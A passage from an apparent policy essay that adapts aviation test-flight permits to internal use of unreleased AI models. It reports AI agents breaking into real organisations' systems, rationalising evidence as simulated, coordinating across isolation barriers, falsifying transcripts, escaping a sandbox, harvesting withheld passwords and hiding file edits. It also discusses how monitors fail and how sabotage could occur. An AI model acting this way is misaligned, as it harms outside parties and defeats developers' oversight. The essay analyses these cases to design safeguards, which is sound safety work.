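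Experimental uncrewed aircraft are a better comparison, since their pilots work from a control station on the ground. Under the FAA's order, only one station may control an aircraft at a time, and a station may not operate several aircraft at once, though seven may share a station if they take turns. Each aircraft must stay inside a mapped flight area, and FAA specialists set procedures for a lost control link and for ending the flight. Before issuing the certificate, an inspector reviews every limitation with a senior member of the operator's staff, such as the chief pilot, to make sure they understand it.

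The equivalent of the pilot in command would be a named employee who starts the agent, can stop it and remains responsible for the run. The agent would not count as crew, however much of the work it did alone. The lost-link procedure is also easy to adapt. If the supervisor's connection or the monitor failed, the system would halt the agent until someone restored the connection or monitor.

The power to break rules in an emergency should stay with the human. In an emergency that requires immediate action, a pilot may break the operating rules as far as needed to deal with it, and must send the FAA a written report on request. An AI agent with the same power could treat any obstacle to its task as an emergency, and so override its limits whenever they got in the way.

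A strict rule of one supervisor for each agent would remove much of the benefit of agents, because a company running one hundred copies would need one hundred people to watch them. But the reason for the rule still applies, because a person's attention is limited. Forty copies that each run for five hours produce 200 hours of activity, which one supervisor can't follow in a working day. The company could measure how long a proper review takes and use that to set the number of copies per supervisor.

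Agents also start other agents, for example to divide a large task. Under the aviation rule on back-up control stations, an operator may take over with a different model of station only if the aircraft's papers already include that model. A permit could similarly let an agent start a helper only if the permit names the helper's checkpoint and tools. The helper would count towards the limit on copies, have the same supervisor as the first agent, and have no access that the first agent lacked. An agent could not pass its permission to an agent outside the run, or accept work from one.

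People aboard other than the crew need their own limits, and both EU flight conditions and the FAA can restrict who they are. When a company uses a model internally, the closest counterparts to these passengers are colleagues who do not operate the model but whose documents it reads or whose code it edits. Telling them that the model has not passed the release gate would at least let them check its work more carefully. The boundary around the model is especially important for people outside the company, because they get no such warning.

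### The Anthropic evaluation incidents

The boundary failed in several tests at Anthropic. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic said all three incidents took place in or through the environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left them connected.

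Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and published an assessment of the models' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms examining new software in isolation. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it concluded they were real. The fourth model was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the attacks it reported needed only basic hacking techniques.

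All four incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so an internal-use permit would have applied to work of this kind. The incidents are also a reason not to treat isolated evaluation as the lowest-risk class of use. The risk is low only if the evaluation is actually isolated, and a company that believes it is may remove the other safeguards.

Before the models did anything, people had mistakenly left the connection open and written instructions that did not name the systems in scope. "You have no internet access" describes the environment but does not forbid anything, so a model that finds a connection has no written limit to apply. An ordinary permit process would probably have caught both mistakes, because the form would have required a list of permitted systems and someone would have tested the connection. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have occurred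 if the environments had been isolated as intended.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. It has since withdrawn that view. Researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from Mythos 5's run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly treated about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet during the run. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company also found recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when that could do harm.

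The researchers then replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that they might be, but did not significantly change its actions. It dropped its original plan only after an unmistakable statement that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The open connection therefore started the incident but does not explain why the model continued.

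Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the test rules out the open connection as an explanation.

METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, has agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. Its autumn 2026 publications about the company cover other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's August risk report. A November report on AI's contribution to Anthropic's research is also separate from the investigation, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*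 in The Indian Express. The findings on biased reasoning therefore rest on the developer's own analysis, which relied heavily on AI models to classify the results.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's incident in the same month, July 2026, involved far more agents. Over several days, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents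 joined the attack.

Here too, part of the boundary was in the wrong place. The agents worked in separate environments but shared a service for installing software, which did not keep its users' activity apart. A permit reviewer who asked what the agents had in common might have noticed this. But the agents also joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope. Most of those that first looked for a way to cheat had received a task that the test's makers had unintentionally made impossible. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

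The agents also delegated work to one another. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. Limiting each agent's tools would not have prevented this, because together the agents reached results that none could have reached alone. The permit would also have to limit the group, including the services its members share and the messages they can exchange.

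The investigators had to rely on AI agents they describe as often unreliable for much of their analysis, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The figures are estimates, but the finding that hundreds of agents coordinated across a supposed barrier does not depend on exact numbers.

### Limits that an agent may work against

The objection is that a flight permit depends on the aircraft being passive, and AI agents are not. Engineers can calculate that a wing is safe up to a certain speed without worrying that the aircraft will try to make the pilot exceed it. An agent with a goal may treat a limit as one more obstacle, and the incidents show that this worry is not only theoretical.

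In aviation, pilots can ignore limits, and some fly too low or take passengers they should not. The authorities respond with training, licences and penalties, and a pilot who breaks the rules can lose the right to fly. An agent combines the roles of pilot and aircraft but lacks the pilot's incentives. A company can retrain an agent or switch it off, but nobody has shown that this prospect deters an agent the way the prospect of losing a licence deters a pilot.

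Limits that depend on the model following instructions are therefore weak. In Anthropic's replays, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, at points close to where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. The model stopped in 90 per cent of the replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and in 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. These replays started from a run that had already gone wrong, so a model might follow the same instruction better in a fresh task. Even so, a written instruction cannot replace closing the connection.

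The objection is much weaker against limits that other systems enforce. A gateway that blocks an address works the same way whatever the agent writes in its reasoning. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. The safety filters of another model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. These tests on known cases may overstate how well the monitors work, but they suggest the missing safeguards mattered.

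Monitors that only read the record afterwards did less well. One type examined the models' written reasoning and missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Agents may also interfere with the record. Those in the Hugging Face incident researched ways to alter their transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. A permit should therefore require a separate system to record what an agent does, in a place the agent cannot write to.

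Reading a sample of the records would not be enough either. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs. If its staff had read a random one per cent of the 141,006 transcripts, they would have had about a 94 per cent chance of missing all six. The company's automated search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed that a model could have reached the internet. It missed the January incident because the company did not know that the set containing that run was connected. A search for boundary failures therefore has to include runs in which the company thinks the boundary held. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious.

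Other coding agents may behave differently from Mythos 5 in these tests. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. In a simulation of the problem, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. The company is cautious about applying either figure to real conditions. But even 30 per cent is far too high for a permit to rely on a model's good conduct, at least for cybersecurity work.

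One way to make this explicit is to state next to each limit what enforces it. Some limits would have a technical block, some would have a monitor that alerts a person, and others would exist only as an instruction to the model. The approver could then judge whether the use is safe by asking whether the blocks and monitors alone would contain an agent that ignored its instructions. If not, the company would need to add a block or remove the access.

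The permit should also give the agent a way to stop. A test pilot who cannot complete a manoeuvre can land and report the problem. The early Opus 4.6 checkpoint broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task, and many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tasks with no legitimate solution. The operating procedures could let an agent end a run unfinished and send the task to a person without receiving a lower score. This option would not prevent a model from continuing, but some of Anthropic's models did try to stop, and it would be very easy to provide.

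## Showing that limited use is safe enough to begin

After writing the limits, an applicant must show that use within them is safe enough to start. Some of the evidence can come only from the use itself, which is why the applicant needs a permit. Aviation authorities therefore accept a lower standard of safety for test flights than for ordinary service, though some proposed flights would still fail to meet it.

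### The meaning of safe flight

European flight conditions must include evidence that the aircraft can fly safely. EASA normally takes this to mean continued safe flight and landing. For a few of the riskier test flights, it accepts the narrower aim of mainly protecting everyone aboard and the people below. That aim doesn't include protecting the aircraft, so a manufacturer may accept more risk to a prototype than to people.

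EASA says a test pilot may not take off knowing that the chance of losing the aircraft is high, even with a parachute and few people below. The applicant must take reasonable care to reduce the risks and must believe that the aircraft has a reasonable chance of finishing the flight without damage or injury. EASA gives no figure for "high" or "reasonable", so the approver has to use judgement.

An internal-use permit could adopt the same priorities. The company might accept damage to a copied repository, but it would have to protect outsiders, and employees whose work the model can reach, about as well as it would after release. The ban on expected losses is perhaps too strict for isolated tests. If an agent wrecks a copied repository on a sealed network, the company loses some computing time, and it may have good reason to run a test it expects to end that way. The ban makes sense on a live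 system, because having a good backup doesn't justify starting an agent that engineers expect to delete the company's files.

The European application also has to list the ways in which the aircraft does not comply with the airworthiness rules. The applicant submits documents supporting the proposed conditions and declares that the aircraft can fly safely under them. The applicant can send missing data later, but should not submit the approval form until the data are complete. An AI developer could similarly attach a list of the release tests that the checkpoint has failed or not yet undergone. That list would show the approver which risks the limits have to cover.

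### Tests before flight

The substantiation an applicant needs depends on how much of the aircraft is new. For an aircraft that will carry extra fuel above its normal maximum weight, EASA expects the reviewer to consider whether the added tanks have vents to the outside, whether they can withstand the pressure difference at maximum altitude even when empty, and whether the pilot can reach a valve that disconnects each one. These questions concern the parts the applicant has changed, since the rest of the aircraft is already approved.

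A new design has no such approved baseline. Section 21.35 of the FAA rules sets out what an applicant for a type certificate must show before the official certification flight tests:

- The aircraft complies with the structural requirements.
- The applicant has completed the necessary ground inspections and tests.
- The aircraft conforms to the type design.
- The FAA has received a report with the results of the applicant's own flight tests.

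The last item means that the manufacturer's pilots have already flown the aircraft, usually on an experimental certificate, before the official tests under section 21.35 begin. That section is therefore not the standard for a first flight. Calculation and ground testing come before the manufacturer's flights, and each step gives some protection to the people who carry out the next.

For each flight test, the applicant must also provide for the crew to exit in an emergency and use parachutes. Testing must stop if the applicant's pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required flight, or if the applicant finds a fault that could make further tests unduly hazardous or their data meaningless. Testing may resume only after the applicant shows it has taken corrective action.

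Two neighbouring rules protect the quality of the evidence. Section 21.33 bars changes to an aircraft between the applicant's conformity checks and its presentation to the FAA for testing, unless the FAA authorises otherwise. Section 21.39 requires a report on how the test instruments were calibrated. The second rule would also be useful for AI, because automated monitors are instruments too. In their applications, developers could report how often each monitor caught the known bad cases that staff gave it.

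The structural requirement is much harder to transfer. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing and test the structure on the ground because the materials behave predictably. No comparable theory predicts how a model will act in an untested situation. But engineers can test the systems around the model. They can try to break through a gateway, restore a repository from its backup, and check that a stop command ends every copy of an agent. An application for early internal use should probably rest mainly on such evidence, supported by tests of the model's behaviour.

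Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model, unlike an aircraft, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners, describes an attempt to measure this from the model's internal activity. In about 29 per cent of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests, researchers found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was in a test. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough that, together with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive picture.

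### Rating the risk of each test

Pilots and engineers also need a way to decide which tests are too dangerous to attempt. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), an order for people who take part in certification flight tests, sets out a method. The test team first asks what could go wrong in the manoeuvre it plans to fly. For each hazard, it lists the causes, then the causes of those causes, and works out the likely effect. It estimates how probable and how severe the hazard would be without precautions, then reads a risk level from a grid such as this one, from a sample plan in the order.

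| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (death of crew or loss of aircraft) | Avoid | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Hazardous (serious injury or significant damage) | Avoid | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Major (slight injury or minor damage) | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Minor (slightly more work for the crew or less safety) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
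| No safety effect | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A low-risk test presents no greater risk than normal operations. Medium risk requires more than routine oversight, and high risk requires close oversight at all levels. Nobody may fly a test rated "avoid" unless the team can reduce the probability or the consequences. The rating before precautions also determines how senior the approver must be. If the team used the rating after precautions, it could send a dangerous test to a junior reviewer because it was too optimistic about its own safeguards.

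The FAA's worked example is a test of minimum control speed, the lowest speed at which a pilot can keep control of an aircraft after an engine fails. The hazard is loss of control, one cause is a stall at low altitude, and the effect could be the loss of the aircraft and crew. The risk is high because the probability is occasional and the severity is catastrophic. As precautions, the team completes the handling and stall tests first, sets a minimum height, monitors the structural loads live and carries only the minimum crew. It also writes an emergency procedure, in which the pilot lowers the nose's angle to the airflow, gains speed and reduces thrust as necessary. Finally, the team considers whether a simulator or another safer method could supply the same data.

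The method suits many of the ordinary accidents an agent can cause. For example, a researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end a single evaluation. The model stopped all similar evaluations on the server, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. A team using the FAA's method would have listed the loss of colleagues' work as a hazard and asked why it could happen. One answer is that the agent could stop other people's jobs. The team could then have restricted it to the researcher's own jobs, which would have worked better than another warning.

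The words in the grid don't have exact meanings. The FAA calls its probability levels subjective and says they are unrelated to the probability values in its design rules. Two careful teams could therefore rate the same test differently. An AI version of the grid would be even less exact, because test pilots have decades of records from similar manoeuvres, while a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

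The severity scale also doesn't go high enough for AI. Its highest level is the death of crew members or the loss of the aircraft, and a catastrophic event that the team considers improbable counts as low risk. That may be acceptable for one aircraft over a desert. An AI developer would need at least one higher level for events that could harm people far outside the company, and should not rate such an event as low risk just because it guesses that the event is improbable.

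### SpaceShipTwo and the hazard nobody listed

A grid contains ratings only for the hazards that someone has written down. On 31 October 2014, SpaceShipTwo, a rocket-powered craft for short trips to the edge of space, broke up during a test flight over California, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The builder, Scaled Composites, was flying under an experimental permit from the FAA's commercial space office, which is separate from the experimental certificate for aircraft but similar in purpose.

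The craft had a "feather", a tail assembly that rotated upwards to slow and steady it as it re-entered the atmosphere. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), the copilot was supposed to unlock the feather at 1.4 times the speed of sound but unlocked it just after 0.8. At that speed, the forces on the tail overpowered the mechanism holding it down, and the feather opened and tore the craft apart.

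FAA rules required the permit application to identify hazards that could result from human error. Scaled did not consider that a pilot might unlock the feather too early. It assumed that pilots would operate the system correctly every time because they had trained in a simulator and would follow the procedures. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* reports that the company had considered how pilots might respond wrongly to a malfunction, but had not adequately addressed errors that began with the pilots. The copilot had extensive flight-test experience and had unlocked the feather at the right speed in numerous simulations. During the flight, he was under time pressure and experienced vibration and loads that the NTSB noted he had not experienced recently.

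The FAA had a chance to correct the analysis. It granted the permit in May 2012 and renewed it a year later. It then reviewed the application again and found that the analysis did not meet the requirements on software and human error. In July 2013 it waived those requirements without a request from Scaled. The agency believed that other precautions in the application would prevent such errors, but it did not know whether they would protect against a single mistake with catastrophic consequences. It then failed to ensure that Scaled was carrying out those precautions, as SpaceNews reported. Changes to the design would have been costly in any case, because Scaled had already built the craft when it began consulting the FAA.

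An AI company could repeat the mistake by assuming that the model will follow its instructions because it did so in tests, or that a supervisor will read every alert. The applicant could work out what would happen if each such assumption failed once. If a single wrong command from an agent or one missed alert could cause the worst outcome on the list, the system needs another barrier before the trial starts.

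Choosing a remote place to fly protected the public in the accident, even though the analysis of the craft was wrong. The wreckage came down over a five-mile area and injured nobody on the ground. That kind of protection is the main reason for accepting incomplete evidence about a prototype, so the accident does not show that the lower standard for test flights is useless.

### The expected-harm argument

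The case for a lower standard can be put in a simple formula:

expected harm ≈ number of uses × chance of a serious event per use × average harm per event

A permit can limit the number of tasks and the harm from each serious event while the probability of such an event is still uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a released model handles 10 million tasks a month, that one task in a million causes a serious event, and that each event costs $100,000 on average. The model would then be expected to cause ten events a month, costing $1 million. A trial of an ungated model might consist of 2,000 tasks in a copied repository, where repairs after a serious event cost $5,000. Even if the ungated model is a thousand times more likely to cause a serious event on each task, the trial would be expected to cause two events, costing $10,000.

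The trial would reach the released model's $1 million only if one task in ten caused a serious event. An approver therefore needs good evidence that the failure rate is far below one in ten, but not an accurate estimate of it. A developer can obtain that evidence much sooner than evidence that the rate is below one in a million.

Equal expected harm would still be a poor test of whether to start. If one task in ten caused a serious event, the trial would produce 200 serious events, and EASA's ban on flights with a known high chance of loss would rule out a comparable flight. The released model also does far more useful work for its $1 million of harm. The FAA tells flight-test teams to accept no unnecessary risk, meaning any risk that does not contribute meaningfully to the task. A trial that teaches the company nothing would break that rule even if its expected harm were low.

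A limit on use can also reduce the chance of a serious event. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Mythos Preview, points out that a model causes deliberate harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. The chance of such harm per use is therefore the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. A developer with little evidence about how likely an attempt is can still make success much less likely, for example by withholding a password that the task does not require.

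The same division explains how Anthropic, in the Mythos Preview system card, could call the model the best-aligned it had released, on essentially every measure, and also say that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it with an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder climbs. The model attempted harmful actions less often than earlier models did, but its attempts were more likely to succeed and could do more damage. Staff also gave it more access and checked on it less often.

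The formula's main weakness is that it treats every use as equally likely to go wrong. A model might behave well on 2,000 routine tasks and badly in the one unusual situation where it could do the most damage. Anthropic expects such coincidences to be rare but possible. Copies of a model also share their faults, so one misleading instruction could cause hundreds of them to fail together. The formula would count the Hugging Face incident, in which about 700 agents joined an attack, as one event with a very large harm. It also leaves out hazards that nobody has thought of. In its analysis, Scaled in effect assigned a probability of zero to the feather being unlocked early.

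### Harms that outlast or escape the limits

The argument for a lower standard depends on the assumption that the permit can limit the harm from each event. That assumption may not hold for three of the most serious hazards, for different reasons.

The risk that someone steals the weights hardly depends on the number of tasks, because a thief can copy them as soon as they exist, whether or not employees are using the model. The risk depends on how long the weights are within reach and how many people and machines have access to them, and internal use adds some risk by increasing both. The permit's limits do not bind a thief, who can remove the safeguards and run the model for any purpose, even after the permit has expired. An early checkpoint may be less capable than the finished model, and stolen weights lose some of their value as better models appear, but the approver cannot use either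 fact to set a reliable upper limit on the harm. A company therefore needs about the same security for its weights during a six-week trial as it needs after release.

Agents could also steal their own weights by copying them to a machine outside the company. A limit can help if it separates the agent's working environment from the systems that hold the weights. In one Mythos Preview test, an early version of the model broke out of a secured computer, but the weights were on a separate system with additional security, and the model showed no ability to reach them. Engineers can test this separation before the permit starts.

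Damage from sabotaging later models may appear only after the trial ends. Four of the six routes to harm that Anthropic examined involve work on AI systems. A model could do deliberately poor safety research across many tasks, undermine one important project, leave hidden weaknesses in code for a future model to use, or corrupt a future model's training data. None of these would necessarily look like an incident at the time. A trial with no recorded sabotage is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, and ending the trial does not repair data and code already in use.

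Anthropic concluded that limits on Mythos Preview's access were not enough on their own to rule out any of the six routes. But the company was using that model heavily in research, training and security, and access limits could be more effective under a narrower permit. If an agent edits only the payroll software and nobody uses its output to train or monitor another model, it has few chances to corrupt a successor. If the agent also helps with training data, restricting it to a few tasks is not much of a safeguard, because one faulty filter can affect a whole training run. For that work, the applicant would need evidence close to the release standard, or independent checks strict enough to make the agent's own reliability less important.

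Of the three, actions on outside systems are most like an aircraft leaving its test area. A tested network boundary can make them much less likely, but if it fails, the number of tasks doesn't limit the harm, which falls on people who never agreed to the trial. The early version of Mythos Preview escaped from the secured computer because a simulated user had told it to try to escape and to message the researcher. It found a way to reach the wider internet from a system that was supposed to connect to only a few services. It sent the message and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

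The posting is more troubling than the escape, but the escape directly affects what it takes to show that limited use is safe. A boundary that held an earlier model may not hold a more capable one, so engineers would have to test it again for each major advance in capability, ideally with a second barrier outside the first to contain a model that escapes.

A lower standard is therefore reasonable for faults that stay inside the trial, such as bad code in a copied repository or an experiment that someone has to repeat. It is much harder to defend for these three hazards. For those, the applicant should show either that a tested barrier blocks the harm or that the model is about as safe as the company would require for release. EASA makes a similar distinction when it interprets safe flight, since it relaxes protection for the aircraft before protection for people on the ground.

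### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has described one review of this kind. With earlier models, its employees could use a checkpoint as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Early signs from training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before wide internal use. During the review, only a small testing group had access, and the model could not work through internal agent tools such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

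Specialists in alignment, security and model internals ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They ran a large automated audit of the model's behaviour, and repeated it with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed. They measured how well it could evade safeguards and checked whether it was hiding dangerous abilities. They tested it on a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents and reviewed its recent behaviour in training. Security staff also tried to persuade it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before allowing agentic use.

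The team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals that conflicted with its developers' intentions. It refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure. But it was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team recommended going ahead, and Anthropic opened the first early version to its staff on 24 February 2026.

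Monitored internal use then revealed problems that the review had missed. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a model searched a computer's memory for passwords and obtained some that staff had deliberately withheld. In another, it posted an internal user's code-related material on a public page against the user's wishes. It also found a way to edit files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using unacceptable means to finish its assigned tasks and had no hidden aim. The review's conclusion about hidden goals was therefore defensible, but the review missed much of the danger from recklessness.

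Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The most worrying behaviour occurred in long agent sessions, which were hard for its automated auditor to imitate. Many of the worst actions were also rare. Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, so a test with a thousand completions would usually contain none. Keeping the testing group small reduced the risk, but it also reduced the variety of work the model attempted. The 24-hour deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. In a retrospective, the company concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier checkpoint.

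A warning had come during training, when the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a short cut. It tried this in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. Anthropic knew of loosely similar behaviour when it opened the model to staff, but it was unclear how that would carry over to real work. The company later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally.

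These results can support arguments both for and against early use. A critic could say that the review cleared a model that later caused dozens of incidents on company systems. Anthropic considers the risk ultimately manageable and used what it learned to adjust the training. It says it has not seen the same severe misbehaviour in the final version, although reckless shortcuts remain in less serious settings. Without internal use, the company might have discovered the problem later, with customers. That possibility supports early use under close monitoring, but it does not explain why the first users needed such broad access.

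Flight-test practice offers a middle course. The FAA recommends that teams build up gradually to a difficult manoeuvre and leave enough time to study the data before the next step. Because the 24-hour review gave little evidence about long agent sessions, a permit based on it could have allowed only short ones at first, without access to shared credentials or public posting. Longer sessions would have required tests in realistic conditions first. The incidents might still have occurred, since short sessions can go wrong too, but an agent without that access would have had fewer ways to cause harm.

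Anthropic said in April that the review had been worth having and that it would repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside its real agent tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on a review before internal use, though the company may still have done one. It reports that in monitored pilot use inside the company, Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. In at least one case, agents working in parallel on mathematics problems used aggressive tactics against one another over shared resources. Under an internal-use permit, the review's results would be part of the substantiation, and staff could not start using the model until the approver had seen them.

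## Deciding who may grant the permit

Someone has to decide whether the applicant's evidence is good enough. At an AI company, that person works for the applicant. The same is true of many European permits to fly, but the aircraft company first needs official approval to make such decisions, and the authority can withdraw that approval.

### How aviation divides the decision

In the United States, FAA inspectors or private individuals designated by the agency issue experimental certificates. Europe separates approving the flight conditions from issuing the permit, and who approves the conditions depends on what is unusual about the flight. If the conditions concern the safety of the design, either EASA or a design organisation with the necessary privilege approves them. This rule applies to an aircraft that does not match an approved design, one that has missed a mandatory safety instruction,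 and a flight outside the approved envelope (the speeds, altitudes, weights and manoeuvres allowed for the aircraft). For simpler cases, such as delivering a new aircraft of an approved design, the competent authority or the organisation that will issue the permit can approve the conditions.

An ungated model would always raise the design question, because there is no approved design to compare it with. The simpler route might still suit a repeat, for example when a company moves a permitted agent to a second isolated copy of a repository and keeps the same checkpoint, tools and safeguards.

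A design or production organisation with the right privilege can also issue the permit, after someone has approved the conditions. It must send the authority copies of the permit and the approved conditions as soon as possible, and within three days. If the organisation finds evidence that the holder is no longer keeping to the permit's conditions, it must revoke the permit immediately and inform the authority without delay. The holder must also accept that the authority may investigate.

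Three days would be too long to wait for the copy when AI agents are involved. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports, based on the state attorney general's account, that the July attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days, so an authority could have received its copy after the attack was over. The copy should probably arrive before an agent's first run, even in a supposedly isolated test and even if the recipient has no power to stop the run.

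In its own certification flight tests, the FAA uses the risk rating to decide who may approve the risk plan. The project's pilot or flight test engineer can approve it for a low-risk test. For a medium-risk test, the approver must be a flight safety officer, or another pilot or engineer who did not help develop the plan, and the person flying may not approve it. A section manager approves high-risk tests, and a manager who is flying the test needs another manager's approval. Approval of the test plan doesn't count as approval of the risk plan, and management must also accept the remaining risk in a separate letter.

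An AI company could adopt most of this without waiting for a regulator. An engineer who needs a coding agent to meet a deadline would not be allowed to approve that agent's permit, and neither would anyone who helped write the application. But sending a risky application up to the chief executive could give the decision to the person with the strongest reason to approve it. An FAA manager does not sell the aircraft, whereas the most senior people at an AI developer answer to investors and may have promised them a product.

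### Earning the right to approve

A European design organisation must show that it can control its own work to be approved. It needs written procedures, enough qualified staff, and a system in which people other than the designers check that a design meets the rules. The approval has a defined scope, and an organisation that wants to fly under conditions outside it must apply to the authority like any other applicant.

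An agency can still supervise a company closely after accepting its methods, as the FAA does under its order on flight-test risk. The order encourages companies that often need certification flight tests to develop a risk process the FAA can accept. The process must at least meet the order's requirements. The FAA documents its acceptance, and the company must submit any later changes for the FAA to check. The agency also reviews each project's risk assessment for hazards or precautions the company missed. FAA crews follow the company's process but can challenge any procedure, and the agency can halt tests it believes are unsafe.

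An AI company could similarly earn a privilege by showing that its approvers refuse bad applications and that its staff can carry out a refusal. An authority might secretly add an application with a deliberate flaw, such as a shared service that connects supposedly separate agents, to the company's ordinary queue and see whether anyone notices. It could order an unannounced stop and time how long the company takes to halt every copy of an agent. It could also compare the incidents predicted in earlier applications with those that occurred. For example, Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview gave little warning of trouble in long agent sessions, so an authority might let the company approve only short ones.

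Fear of losing the privilege could also make a company more careful. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that a drug maker always has new products waiting for approval and earns most from the newest, so even a profitable firm has strong reasons to behave well in front of the regulator. An AI developer with a steady supply of new checkpoints is in a similar position, because if it lost the right to approve its own permits, every later checkpoint would have to wait for someone else's approval.

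### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of delegation in aviation involved certification, a stricter process than granting a permit for test flights. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Two of the airliners later crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor.

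The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest because Boeing employed the people meant to represent the FAA. In several cases, these employees had not passed on important information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change.

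An internal-use permit could fail in all of these ways. A company's approver may hesitate to refuse the managers who set their pay. An outside authority that sees only the company's summary may not know which questions to ask. The change to MCAS is perhaps the closest parallel, since an AI developer can extend a model's training or give it a new tool after the review.

Delegation survived the inquiries. A committee of experts appointed by the US transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that it was a sound method that the FAA should improve and keep. The practical argument is that an agency cannot employ enough specialists to check every detail of every aircraft, and the engineers who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. Congress also kept delegation when it reformed certification in December 2020, but it required the FAA to approve the individual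 employees who act for it and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with their work.

Both protections would be useful at an AI company. An outside body would have to agree to the appointment of each approver, and a manager could not dismiss or move an approver for refusing a permit. Neither measure would make the approver independent, but both would make it harder for the company to ignore the approver. The authority would also need some staff who understood the models well enough to notice when a hazard had been left out. Despite its long experience with aircraft, the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough, and no government agency has comparable experience with frontier models.

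### Who decides at AI companies

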